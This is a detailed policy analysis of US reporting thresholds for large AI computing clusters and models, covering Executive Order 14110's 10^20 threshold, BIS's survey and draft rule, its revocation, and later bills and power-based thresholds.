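Some critics objected to measuring computing power at all. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank, called it a poor measure of a model's risk in its comments on the proposed rule. It argued that some models that take a lot of computing could be nearly harmless, while a better-performing model that took less could be far more dangerous. It recommended thresholds based on performance, which officials would revise as AI improved.

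The Center also noted that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, had published draft guidelines that judged models by their capabilities. The Center conceded that how a model's capabilities relate to the harm it might cause can be unclear, but considered capability a much better starting point than computing power.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agree in *Training Compute Thresholds* that computing power is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk, but none of these links is exact. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that scores rose sharply only in versions that took about 2 × 10^22 operations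 to train.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend computing power as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve closer examination. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test and forecasts of its abilities are unreliable. Tests are also imperfect because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and developers can choose the tests that suit them.

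The filter also benefits small developers. By the paper's estimate, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so the threshold left out anyone who couldn't spend that much. The paper compares this approach with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine first, even though it doesn't measure harm.

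This reply is persuasive for models as long as the filter triggers only light duties. Heim and Koessler make that a condition, and would use tests of the model to decide which costly safeguards a developer needs. The order roughly followed this pattern, since it required reports and did not restrict what companies could build.

The Center's argument is hard to apply to clusters, because a cluster has no abilities to test. Officials could judge a cluster by the models its users had trained, but a new cluster would have none, and the order already required separate reports on models. The Center mentioned clusters only in passing in its comments and suggested no performance test for them. It also accepted part of the case for reporting, that data on the US AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

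A cluster's capacity is weaker evidence of risk than the number of operations used to train a model, because it shows how much training could take place there, whether or not any has. This is a good reason for cluster owners to have lighter duties than developers, as they did under the order. Capacity is a direct measure if officials only want to know how much AI computing the country has and where it is.

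### A fixed number in a fast-moving field

The order relied on regular updates, but in the nearly 15 months it was in force, BIS published only one draft, the proposed rule, which kept the figure of 10^20. BIS expected to revise the parameters as technology advanced, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that officials review a threshold at least every couple of months.

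It isn't obvious whether an update should have raised or lowered the threshold. Clusters keep getting faster, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year, which is a reason to raise it. But training methods also get more efficient, so training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. The table shows where each policy would have taken the threshold by the end of November 2026. The rising threshold follows the leading machines' growth of 2.5 times a year. The falling threshold uses the older estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months.

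| Policy since October 2023 | Threshold in November 2026 (OP/s) | H100s needed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it fixed | 1.0 × 10^20 | 101,000 |
| Raise it with the leading machines | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1,700,000 |
| Lower it with algorithmic efficiency | 5.8 × 10^18 | 5,900 |

The rising and falling thresholds end up almost 300 times apart because they serve different aims. The rising one keeps reporting limited to the owners of the very largest machines. The falling one continues to cover every cluster that could train a model as capable as those that worried officials in 2023, but it requires far more owners to report. The order didn't specify which aim should guide the updates.

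*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that a threshold for models should fall no faster than efficiency improves, because society may also get better at coping with models of a given ability. Cheaper hardware lets more organizations build a model of a given size, but doesn't make that model more dangerous. The paper also suggests a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. That would avoid repeated rulemaking, but officials would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

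Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, which strengthens the case for lowering the model threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He considers training computation an insufficient guide to a model's abilities. His examples come from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors as "loss". Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for doing tasks well.

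Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from tests with different settings.

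In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the operations in pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only around 1% to the total. They expected improvements after pretraining to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. The o3 score counts against this recommendation because it suggests that later stages can outweigh a clear advantage in pretraining.

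Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower model threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss capable models, IT之家 reports. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Lowering the cluster threshold in proportion would bring it to 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,100 H100s at 16 bits.

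In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might become dangerous sooner than expected. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" could still be true if Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations, and that the implications depend on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require.

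The figures weaken the case for the cluster threshold less than the case for the model threshold. A developer that uses relatively few operations to train one model may still need a very large cluster for experiments and for serving customers, and McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research. The cluster threshold would therefore identify most of the companies that supply leading developers.

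Counting hardware also has one advantage over counting training compute. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers can make a model more capable by having it do more calculation each time it answers. This calculation doesn't add to the model's training total, but it does require chips, which a measure of a cluster's capacity includes.

The cluster threshold works less well for identifying everyone who could train a leading model. If such a model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, a cluster with a tenth of the threshold capacity can train it in 87 days at 40% utilization.

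### Capacity and use

The order did not require cluster reports to describe what a cluster was doing. The same chips can carry out one long training run, many short ones, a scientific simulation or millions of conversations with a finished model. A test of speed alone also leaves out memory, which limits how large a model the chips can hold and how quickly they can fetch data.

A single answer from a trained model takes far less computing than training it did, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. Over time, its answers can take several orders of magnitude more computing than its training. A company might therefore build a much larger cluster to serve more customers, with no plan to train a larger model.

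Scientific computing was a smaller problem at 10^20, because no known government or university machine had reached that speed. Frontier, a scientific supercomputer, would have exceeded a threshold of 10^19. Lowering the threshold to include more clusters that could train frontier models would therefore also have included more machines used mainly for other work.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a cluster is training a large model or doing other work. Training draws a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulations and financial modeling. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power would mistake other work for training.

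Cloud companies can also see network traffic and how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues describe software that was trained on more than 3,000 computing jobs and identified AI work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so the results may not hold for frontier training in commercial data centers. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

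The main argument for measuring a cluster's capacity is that it stays the same when the owner switches chips from serving customers to training models. Capacity therefore limits what anyone could train on the cluster. A cloud company can calculate this limit for each customer from its billing records.

Officials might also reasonably have wanted to know about clusters that only run finished models. Heim and colleagues argue that the computing power used to run a model reflects how many copies are running and how fast they work. If the model is capable enough to cause harm, both could affect how much harm it causes.

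Information about use would have to come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal from September 2026, includes figures on how a developer allocates its computing power. Such figures could distinguish a company training a new model from one using an identical cluster to answer customers' questions. They would also reveal more about a company's plans than the location and total capacity that the order required companies to report.

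## From mandatory survey to revocation: how the reporting scheme ran and ended

The order bound cluster owners only indirectly, by instructing the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to have required such reports only once, in a survey at the start of 2024. BIS then drafted a permanent system of quarterly reports but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

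### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models, which had to answer. The September 2024 notice in the Federal Register calls the survey "mandatory", while the BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls it a "pilot survey". Neither document includes any answers or the number of companies that replied.

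The best evidence of what the survey asked is in the comments that SIIA, the software trade association, sent BIS about the proposed rule. SIIA's suggested changes to the survey imply that BIS had asked for scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of a model's general ability), and had asked about the role of outside evaluators and a possible "pause" in development or deployment. These topics all concern models, but the survey may also have asked about clusters, because BIS wrote that it collected information under section 4.2(a), which contains both reporting duties.

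If the survey asked about clusters, companies could have reported few, if any, in operation above the threshold, since the earliest such US site in Epoch AI's data dates from August 2024. BIS could have learned of such sites from companies' plans. But there is no sign that it repeated the survey, so it may never have received a formal report of a working cluster above the threshold.

The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", but the government still has to make the demand. BIS had no regulation in force and had chosen the survey's recipients for their models. A cloud company with a huge cluster but no models of its own might therefore have received no survey and had no deadline to meet. Although the White House had announced that the cluster duty was in force, it is doubtful that such a company broke the law by not reporting.

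### Quarterly notices under the proposed rule

The proposed rule would have replaced the survey with a regular procedure:

1. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company with "applicable activities" emails BIS. These activities are a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the rule's threshold. The notice also has to include any that the company plans for the next six months.
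2. BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days but can ask for more time.
4. For the next seven quarters, the company has to write to BIS even if it has nothing new, to affirm that fact. After seven such statements in a row, it can stop until it has new activities.

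Suppose the rule had taken effect and a company planned to acquire a qualifying cluster in September 2025. The company would have reported the plan in its April notice, which covered the period to 15 October, and again in July. It would have reported the acquisition itself in October. If it had no other reportable activity, it would then have sent seven statements, the last in July 2027.

Companies that had completed the 2024 survey would have reported only additions and changes. BIS could choose its questions, but the draft rule required them to cover four topics, all about models. A cloud company that owned a cluster would therefore have been asked about model weights it might not have. The order required owners to report a cluster's location and total computing power. The draft rule mentions neither, though BIS would presumably have asked about both.

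The rule also changed who had to report. The order covered companies, individuals and other organizations without mentioning nationality. The rule covered a "covered U.S. person", which meant:

- any US citizen or permanent resident;
- any other individual located in the United States;
- any organization formed under US law, along with its foreign branches.

The definition covered universities and nonprofit organizations. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas directly rather than through a US subsidiary seems to have fallen outside it. A US company's branch in Indonesia was covered, but a subsidiary incorporated there arguably was not.

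Existing BIS regulations would have made all the answers confidential. The proposed section has no penalty clause, but the Defense Production Act already makes it a crime to willfully refuse a demand for information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company that could afford such a cluster, but the threat of prosecution might have mattered more.

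### Clusters that were already running

The order covered anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, and possession continues for as long as the owner has the machines. The draft regulation replaced "possess" with "coming into possession of", which happens only once for each owner of a cluster.

Under a literal reading of the new wording, BIS would have collected a record of acquisitions rather than a list of existing clusters. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and had no plans to extend it would have had nothing to report. A company that had already reported its cluster would have sent BIS seven statements that it had no applicable activities, even with 100,000 chips still running, and then stopped reporting. BIS would not necessarily have found out if an owner dismantled a cluster.

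BIS may not have intended any of this. In the explanatory part of its notice, it kept the order's verb "possess" and expected a company to keep filing "for as long as it continues to meet the reporting requirements". It is also unclear whether adding chips to an existing cluster would have counted as "developing" it. If not, an owner could have reported a cluster just over the threshold and then doubled it without telling BIS.

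Three business groups raised the problem of repeat reporting. SIIA asked whether clusters "in continuous use" needed ongoing reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, proposed that after the first report, an owner with no new developments would only affirm that the cluster was still operating. This was better for both sides than the draft's literal wording, because the owner would only have had to send an email each time and BIS would have had an up-to-date list.

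### Was 5,000 hours a year too low?

BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 for each of 15 companies, which CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all considered too low. The 333 hours is the minimum for each company, although the Chamber described it as the maximum that BIS expected. If only five companies report, the same total comes to 1,000 hours each.

Spread over four quarters, 333 hours is about 83 hours per report, or two weeks' work for one person. The Chamber listed five groups of staff who would have to contribute: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. Shared equally, 83 hours is about 17 hours per group each quarter. The estimate looks optimistic for a company reporting on both models and clusters, especially if it had to supply test results. BIS did not explain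 how it reached this figure. It planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industrial surveys and thought the extra hours would not change the burden estimate for that approval.

None of the three groups offered its own figure, however, and even a large error in the estimate would hardly have mattered. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $1 million a year. Even ten times that is very little compared with the $3.3 billion that Epoch AI estimated for a single site of about the threshold size. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but few could have afforded a cluster or a training run above the thresholds. A company with clusters but no models would have had less work than estimated, because it could calculate a theoretical peak from its purchase records.

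The groups had a better case on frequency. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. Since each notice covered the next six months, a quarterly schedule would have made companies announce most of their plans twice. Reporting twice a year would still have covered every date once, although BIS would have learned of changed plans up to three months later. Reporting once a year would have left half of each year uncovered unless BIS extended the window to twelve months. That gap would have been serious, because in Epoch AI's data the number of operating US sites over the threshold at 16 bits rose from none to 11 between 20 January and the end of December 2025.

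CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. Thirty days seems ample for reporting a cluster's location and capacity, but it is a tighter limit for a detailed account of how a company tests its models. BIS could have set a different deadline for each.

CCIA and the Chamber asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. The Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure probably made an exemption unnecessary, but including one in the rule would have had no downside. SIIA's objection to email was more important, because each company's first notice would have revealed its plans for the next six months, and BIS wanted it sent to an ordinary email address. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the password arrives in the same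 inbox. It recommended something like the secure web portal that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA uses to collect statements from software suppliers.

### Reports from outsiders and a chip registry

Other commenters thought BIS would learn too little because it would hear only from the companies. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties. It also recommended that BIS be able to request reports between quarters in case of a sudden breakthrough.

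IAPS was thinking mostly of evaluators and civil society groups, who know more about models than about buildings. But outside reports could also have worked well for clusters. A landlord, an electricity supplier or a building contractor would know about a site of this size, and Epoch AI finds such sites from permits and satellite images without their owners' help. A tip could have prompted BIS to send a survey to a company it had overlooked.

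IAPS also recommended that BIS pass safety-critical information to other organizations, perhaps as a clearing house that sorted reports and decided who needed them. This would have been harder to carry out, because the Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure would have hindered routine sharing outside the government. Information from voluntary tips might have had a different status.

Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, proposed a registry of large clusters on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The registry would have listed the individual chips in each cluster. Chipmakers would have reported large sales and the buyers' identities, data centers the types and numbers of chips they held, and developers the hardware they trained on. Security features built into the chips could later have confirmed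 the chips' locations. Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week and wanted their workers to have a confidential channel.

The registry's main advantage is that officials could have checked one company's report against another's. If a chipmaker had reported selling 120,000 H100s to a company that reported no cluster, BIS would have known to ask about the chips. A registry would also have been a standing list, which would have avoided the problem with "coming into possession". But it would have needed far more data than the proposed rule, including a record of every resale.

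Chaudhry's choice of definition was also awkward, because he recommended using the order's interim definition word for word in the registry while BIS was proposing a different test in the same rulemaking. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links could have belonged in the registry without being reportable under the rule. The registry would also have had the interim definition's gaps, such as not specifying numerical precision. And if sellers had reported only sales large enough to make a whole cluster, a buyer could have avoided being reported by ordering in smaller batches.

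### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster had expected a dispute over whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 could support these duties. BIS made the case for its legal authority in the proposed rule. The act lets the president obtain information needed to administer it, explicitly including studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 had earlier delegated that power to the Commerce Department.

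BIS then had to connect AI to defense. It gave examples of manufacturers using AI in aircraft, devices that intercept signals, and software that detects cyberattacks. More powerful models could improve all of these, so the government needed to know how many companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. It could then decide whether to stimulate more development. BIS asked about safety tests because an unreliable model would be dangerous in a weapon, and about security because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on. It also argued that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used these models.

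The argument against BIS starts from the same provision. The act allows demands for information "necessary or appropriate" to carrying out the act, whose purpose is to ensure that industry can supply the country's defense. That may cover asking how many advanced models American companies can build, but it is less clear that it covers asking every quarter whether a commercial chatbot helps people make biological weapons. The second question is close to ordinary safety regulation, for which an agency would normally need a law on the subject. BIS's reasoning also has no obvious limit, because armed forces buy almost everything and enemies can misuse much of it.

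The cluster duty is much easier to defend than the model duty. A survey of how much computing capacity the country has, and where, is plainly a study of industrial capability, and BIS has long surveyed other industries about their production and technology. The reporting was unusual because it had no end date, but the act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation", and nothing in the passage that BIS quoted limits a study to a single occasion.

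The business groups did not dispute BIS's authority in their comments. SIIA acknowledged BIS's responsibilities under the act and asked only that it keep its questions "narrowly tailored" to national defense. The order ended before any court ruled on BIS's authority.

### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

The order used its cluster definition a second time in section 4.2(c)(iii), a provision on foreigners who rent computing from American cloud companies and might use it to train models for cyberattacks. The cloud company would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. In his letter to Congress, published with the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden presented the provision as a response to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015.

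For domestic purposes, meeting either the order's model test or its cluster test triggered a report. Section 4.2(c)(iii) joined the tests with "and", so a model had to meet both. The next table shows the difference but omits the lower threshold for biological models.

| Training run | Cluster | Domestic duties, section 4.2(a) | Foreign customer's run, section 4.2(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Meets the definition | Developer reports the model, owner reports the cluster | Cloud company reports the run |
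| Over 10^26 operations | Does not meet it | Developer reports the model | No report |
| 10^26 operations or fewer | Meets the definition | Owner reports the cluster | No report |
| 10^26 operations or fewer | Does not meet it | No report | No report |

The "and" meant that the cluster test could only exempt training runs. A foreign customer could have rented 60,000 H100s in each of two cities and trained a single model on all of them. Each site could have performed about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, so neither would have met the definition at that precision. The cloud company would not have had to report the run, however long it lasted.

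The test also measured the whole cluster rather than the part the customer rented. A customer with 20,000 H100s would need about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. That run would count if the chips were part of a cluster of 110,000, but not if they were alone in a building. Section 4.2(c) also had no lower threshold for biological models, so a foreign customer, unlike an American developer, could train one with 10^24 operations without triggering a report.

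Dropping the cluster test would have been simpler and served the purpose better. A cloud company can calculate the operations in a customer's run from the number of chips and the hours billed, without deciding what counts as a single datacenter.

Section 4.2(c) also differed from the domestic duties in its timing. It gave the Secretary 90 days to propose regulations, and cloud companies would not have to report until the department issued a final rule. The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. That order had called for a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and the proposal combined this requirement with the new reports on training.

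According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a cloud company would have had to report when it knew of a transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The "could result" condition is easy to meet, since any customer who rents enough chips could train a model on them.

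At the end of 2024, the department planned to finish both the cluster reporting rule and the cloud rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), published on 30 December, lists them at the final rule stage. The order was revoked three weeks later.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The text of Order 14148, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), is mostly a list of 78 earlier orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, and the text gives no reason specific to AI for revoking it. The same publication includes a letter of 17 March 2025 from Trump to the Speaker of the House, confirming that Order 14148 revoked the AI order.

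Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation had already happened. Some accounts, such as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*, still credit Order 14179 with revoking Biden's AI order. The mistake is understandable because Order 14179 is entirely about AI and, in its opening paragraph, "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* describes Order 14179 as following the repeal.

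Order 14179 required three senior White House officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the Biden order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". If agencies could not do this immediately, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. They had little to undo on clusters, because the survey was a year old and the reporting rule had never taken effect.

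### What became of the two draft rules

BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn either rule. In September 2025, almost eight months after the revocation, the reporting rule was still on the department's agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) again lists it at the final rule stage, under its original title. This is weak evidence that the Trump administration wanted to finish the rule, because entries can carry over from one edition of an agenda to the next. However, the same list includes an entry for "rescinding" another Biden-era AI rule, on chip exports, so officials had reviewed at least some of the AI material and left this entry unchanged.

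That article's highlights omit the cloud rule, but so does the list of withdrawn rules in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the agenda from the same month. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

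Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists neither rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. It covers only rules that affect international trade, so BIS may have dropped the two rules or the firm may have left them out. A proposed rule binds nobody, but it also has no set expiry date, so without a withdrawal notice it is most accurate to say that the department abandoned both unfinished.

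The cloud rule kept more of its legal basis than the reporting rule did. Executive Order 13984 is not among the 78 items Trump revoked, and he wrote to the Speaker that the national emergency over cyber activity remains in effect. The department could therefore still require cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities. The instruction to make them report training runs came from the Biden order and ended with it. In 2026 BIS turned to export controls instead, issuing an interim rule on remote access to advanced computing. It presents the rule as matching its controls on shipping the hardware (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

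No general duty to report large clusters survived under this scheme. The power behind the 2024 survey came from the Defense Production Act and reached BIS through Executive Order 13603, which Trump also left in place. Order 14148 includes a clause preserving the authority that the law gives to agencies. As long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force, BIS can send cluster owners another mandatory survey without a new AI order. Neither of Trump's orders required BIS to discard the answers to the 2024 survey.

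## What later laws and proposals use instead

No federal law or regulation replaced the interim definition after Trump revoked the order, and as of December 2026 there is no general US federal duty to report computing capacity. One Senate bill reused most of the definition's wording, but it lapsed about two weeks after it was introduced. Later laws and proposals mostly measure size by electrical power, and the disclosure bills among them cover energy and water.

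### The Senate bill that kept 10^20

On 19 December 2024, a month before the order's revocation, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Its definition of "covered data center" is the order's cluster test with some words removed and others moved.

| Element | The order | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
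| What it defines | "any computing cluster" | A "covered data center", meaning a set of machines |
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | "physically co-located" |
| Network | "transitively connected" by links of over 100 Gbit/s | "including those connected" by links of over 100 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second | The same number, written out with twenty zeros |
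| Training | "for training AI", placed after the capacity | For training "covered frontier" models, placed after the network speed |

The most important change is the word "including". The order required a fast network, but the bill gives one only as an example, so co-located machines with slow links would count too. That answers the objection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that slow networks are cheap to replace. However, "those connected" could also mean machines elsewhere that a fast network joins to the site, in which case Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites might count as one data center. The narrower reading is more natural, because "those" follows a phrase about co-located machines.

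Leaving out "in a single datacenter" makes it easier to count a whole campus as one cluster. Meta's five buildings of H100s stand close together, so they are arguably co-located whether or not each building is a separate datacenter.

The new position of the training phrase causes more trouble. If the phrase applies only to the network example, any speed on a data sheet can count toward the capacity, and an owner could reach the threshold with about 25,300 H100s by using the 8-bit speed with sparsity. If the phrase applies to the whole definition, the definition covers only machines for training models that meet the bill's own test. Part of that test is whether people in the United States can use the model, so an owner would have to know this about a model that might not exist yet.

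BIS had already dealt with sparsity in its proposed rule three months earlier, but the senators used the older text. They also wrote the 10^20 threshold into the bill itself, so only another act of Congress could have changed it. The Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the bill's definition of a frontier model every two years, but the bill has no such procedure for data centers. By June 2026, 23 US sites exceeded the threshold at 16-bit precision.

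### What the bill asked of owners

The bill would have required owners of covered data centers to report each site's location and owner. Unlike the order, it did not require them to report computing power, so officials would have known that a site exceeded the threshold but not by how much.

In other respects the duty was simpler than BIS's draft. It applied to "any person who owns" a covered data center, so it included clusters that were already running, which BIS's phrase "coming into possession" might have left out. It also covered a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas. It did not cover plans or sites under construction, and it was unclear whether landlords had to report. The data center was defined as a set of machines, which suggests that the owner of the chips should report, but the report had to name the owner of "the facility". At a site like Prometheus, the chips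 and the facility sometimes belong to different companies.

An owner who failed to comply would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, about 11% of the estimated cost of Meta's Los Lunas site when it was about the threshold size.

These reports were a small part of the bill, whose main purpose was to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Companies would have had to test a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before releasing it. The office could have taken 90 days to review the results and could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

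The bill dropped the cluster test for foreign customers. Cloud companies and sellers of certain advanced chips would have had to follow new standards for checking customers' identities, whatever the size of the cluster. This would have removed the exemption that section 4.2(c) of the order gave to training runs on smaller clusters, although the bill did not require a report of each large run.

The Senate referred S. 5616 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day the bill was introduced. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and bills that had not passed by then lapsed.

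### Counting exported chips

In January 2025, BIS went back to counting computing capacity in its AI Diffusion rule, which set worldwide controls on exports of advanced chips. The rule allotted most countries 790 million units each of Total Processing Performance through 2027. This export-control measure is speed multiplied by bit length. The allotment equals about 49,900 H100s, and is almost exactly what a cluster at the order's threshold would have if its owner rated it at 8 bits.

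The resemblance may be a coincidence, and the two numbers served different purposes. The allotment applied to a country's total imports over several years, whoever bought the chips and wherever they installed them, so it needed no definition of a cluster. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Ten to the twentieth in megawatts

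The Trump administration's own definition of a large AI site uses electricity. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order of 23 July 2025, defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. To compare this with the older threshold, one has to convert operations per second into power:

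megawatts = number of chips × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000

Power per chip depends on the equipment. In Sastry and colleagues' example, 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip for the servers. Adding an assumed 25% for networking, storage and cooling raises this to about 1.56 kilowatts. For the GB200, Meta's 150-megawatt site with 83,000 chips averages about 1.81 kilowatts per chip, if the 150 megawatts covers everything on the site.

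| Chip and precision | Chips needed for 10^20 | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 158 |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | 79 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 40,000 | 72 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 20,000 | 36 |

The old threshold therefore corresponds to between about 36 and 158 megawatts for these two generations of chip. Los Lunas falls within this range, with 87 megawatts for its computers when it was about the threshold size.

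A power threshold avoids the arguments over precision and sparsity, because a site's power draw doesn't depend on which performance figure its owner cites from the data sheet. An electricity supplier can also check the figure. The drawback is that each generation of chips does more computing with the same power. At 16 bits, 100 megawatts can power H100s performing about 6.3 × 10^19 operations per second, or GB200s performing about 1.4 × 10^20.

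This drift has one benefit for a reporting duty, which is that a limit set in megawatts corresponds to more computing power over time, so ordinary sites exceed it more slowly than they would a fixed computing limit. They still exceed it, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year.

### A threshold that owners want to exceed

The July 2025 order uses its 100 megawatts to decide who gets help. A "Qualifying Project" can receive federal loans, grants or tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and access to federal land. A data center project can qualify in any of four ways:

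- a commitment of at least $500 million in capital spending;
- more than 100 megawatts of additional electrical load;
- a role in protecting national security;
- designation by one of four cabinet secretaries.

Every data center project qualifies by the second route, because the definition of such a project already requires more than 100 megawatts of new load. The other three routes are therefore unnecessary for data centers.

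The order counts load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". A site that only runs finished models therefore counts, which the 2023 phrase "for training AI" left unclear. The threshold applies to new load, so adding 90 megawatts to a 300-megawatt site does not qualify as a data center project, but building a new 110-megawatt site does. The order also does not define "facility", so it is still unclear whether the term means one building or a whole campus. An owner would prefer the broader reading under this order, because a larger project is more likely to qualify.

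The order does not require anyone to report computing capacity. It revokes Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which Biden signed six days before leaving office.

### The disclosure bills of 2026

Bills in Congress set lower thresholds because their sponsors are concerned about the resources data centers take from their neighbors. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), which would require reports from data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. It would exempt data centers used only by the federal government.

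An operator would file an estimate 180 days before opening a site and a report every year afterward. The reports would cover:

- how much water the site used each month, and from what source;
- monthly electricity use, peak demand and any power generated on site;
- greenhouse gas emissions;
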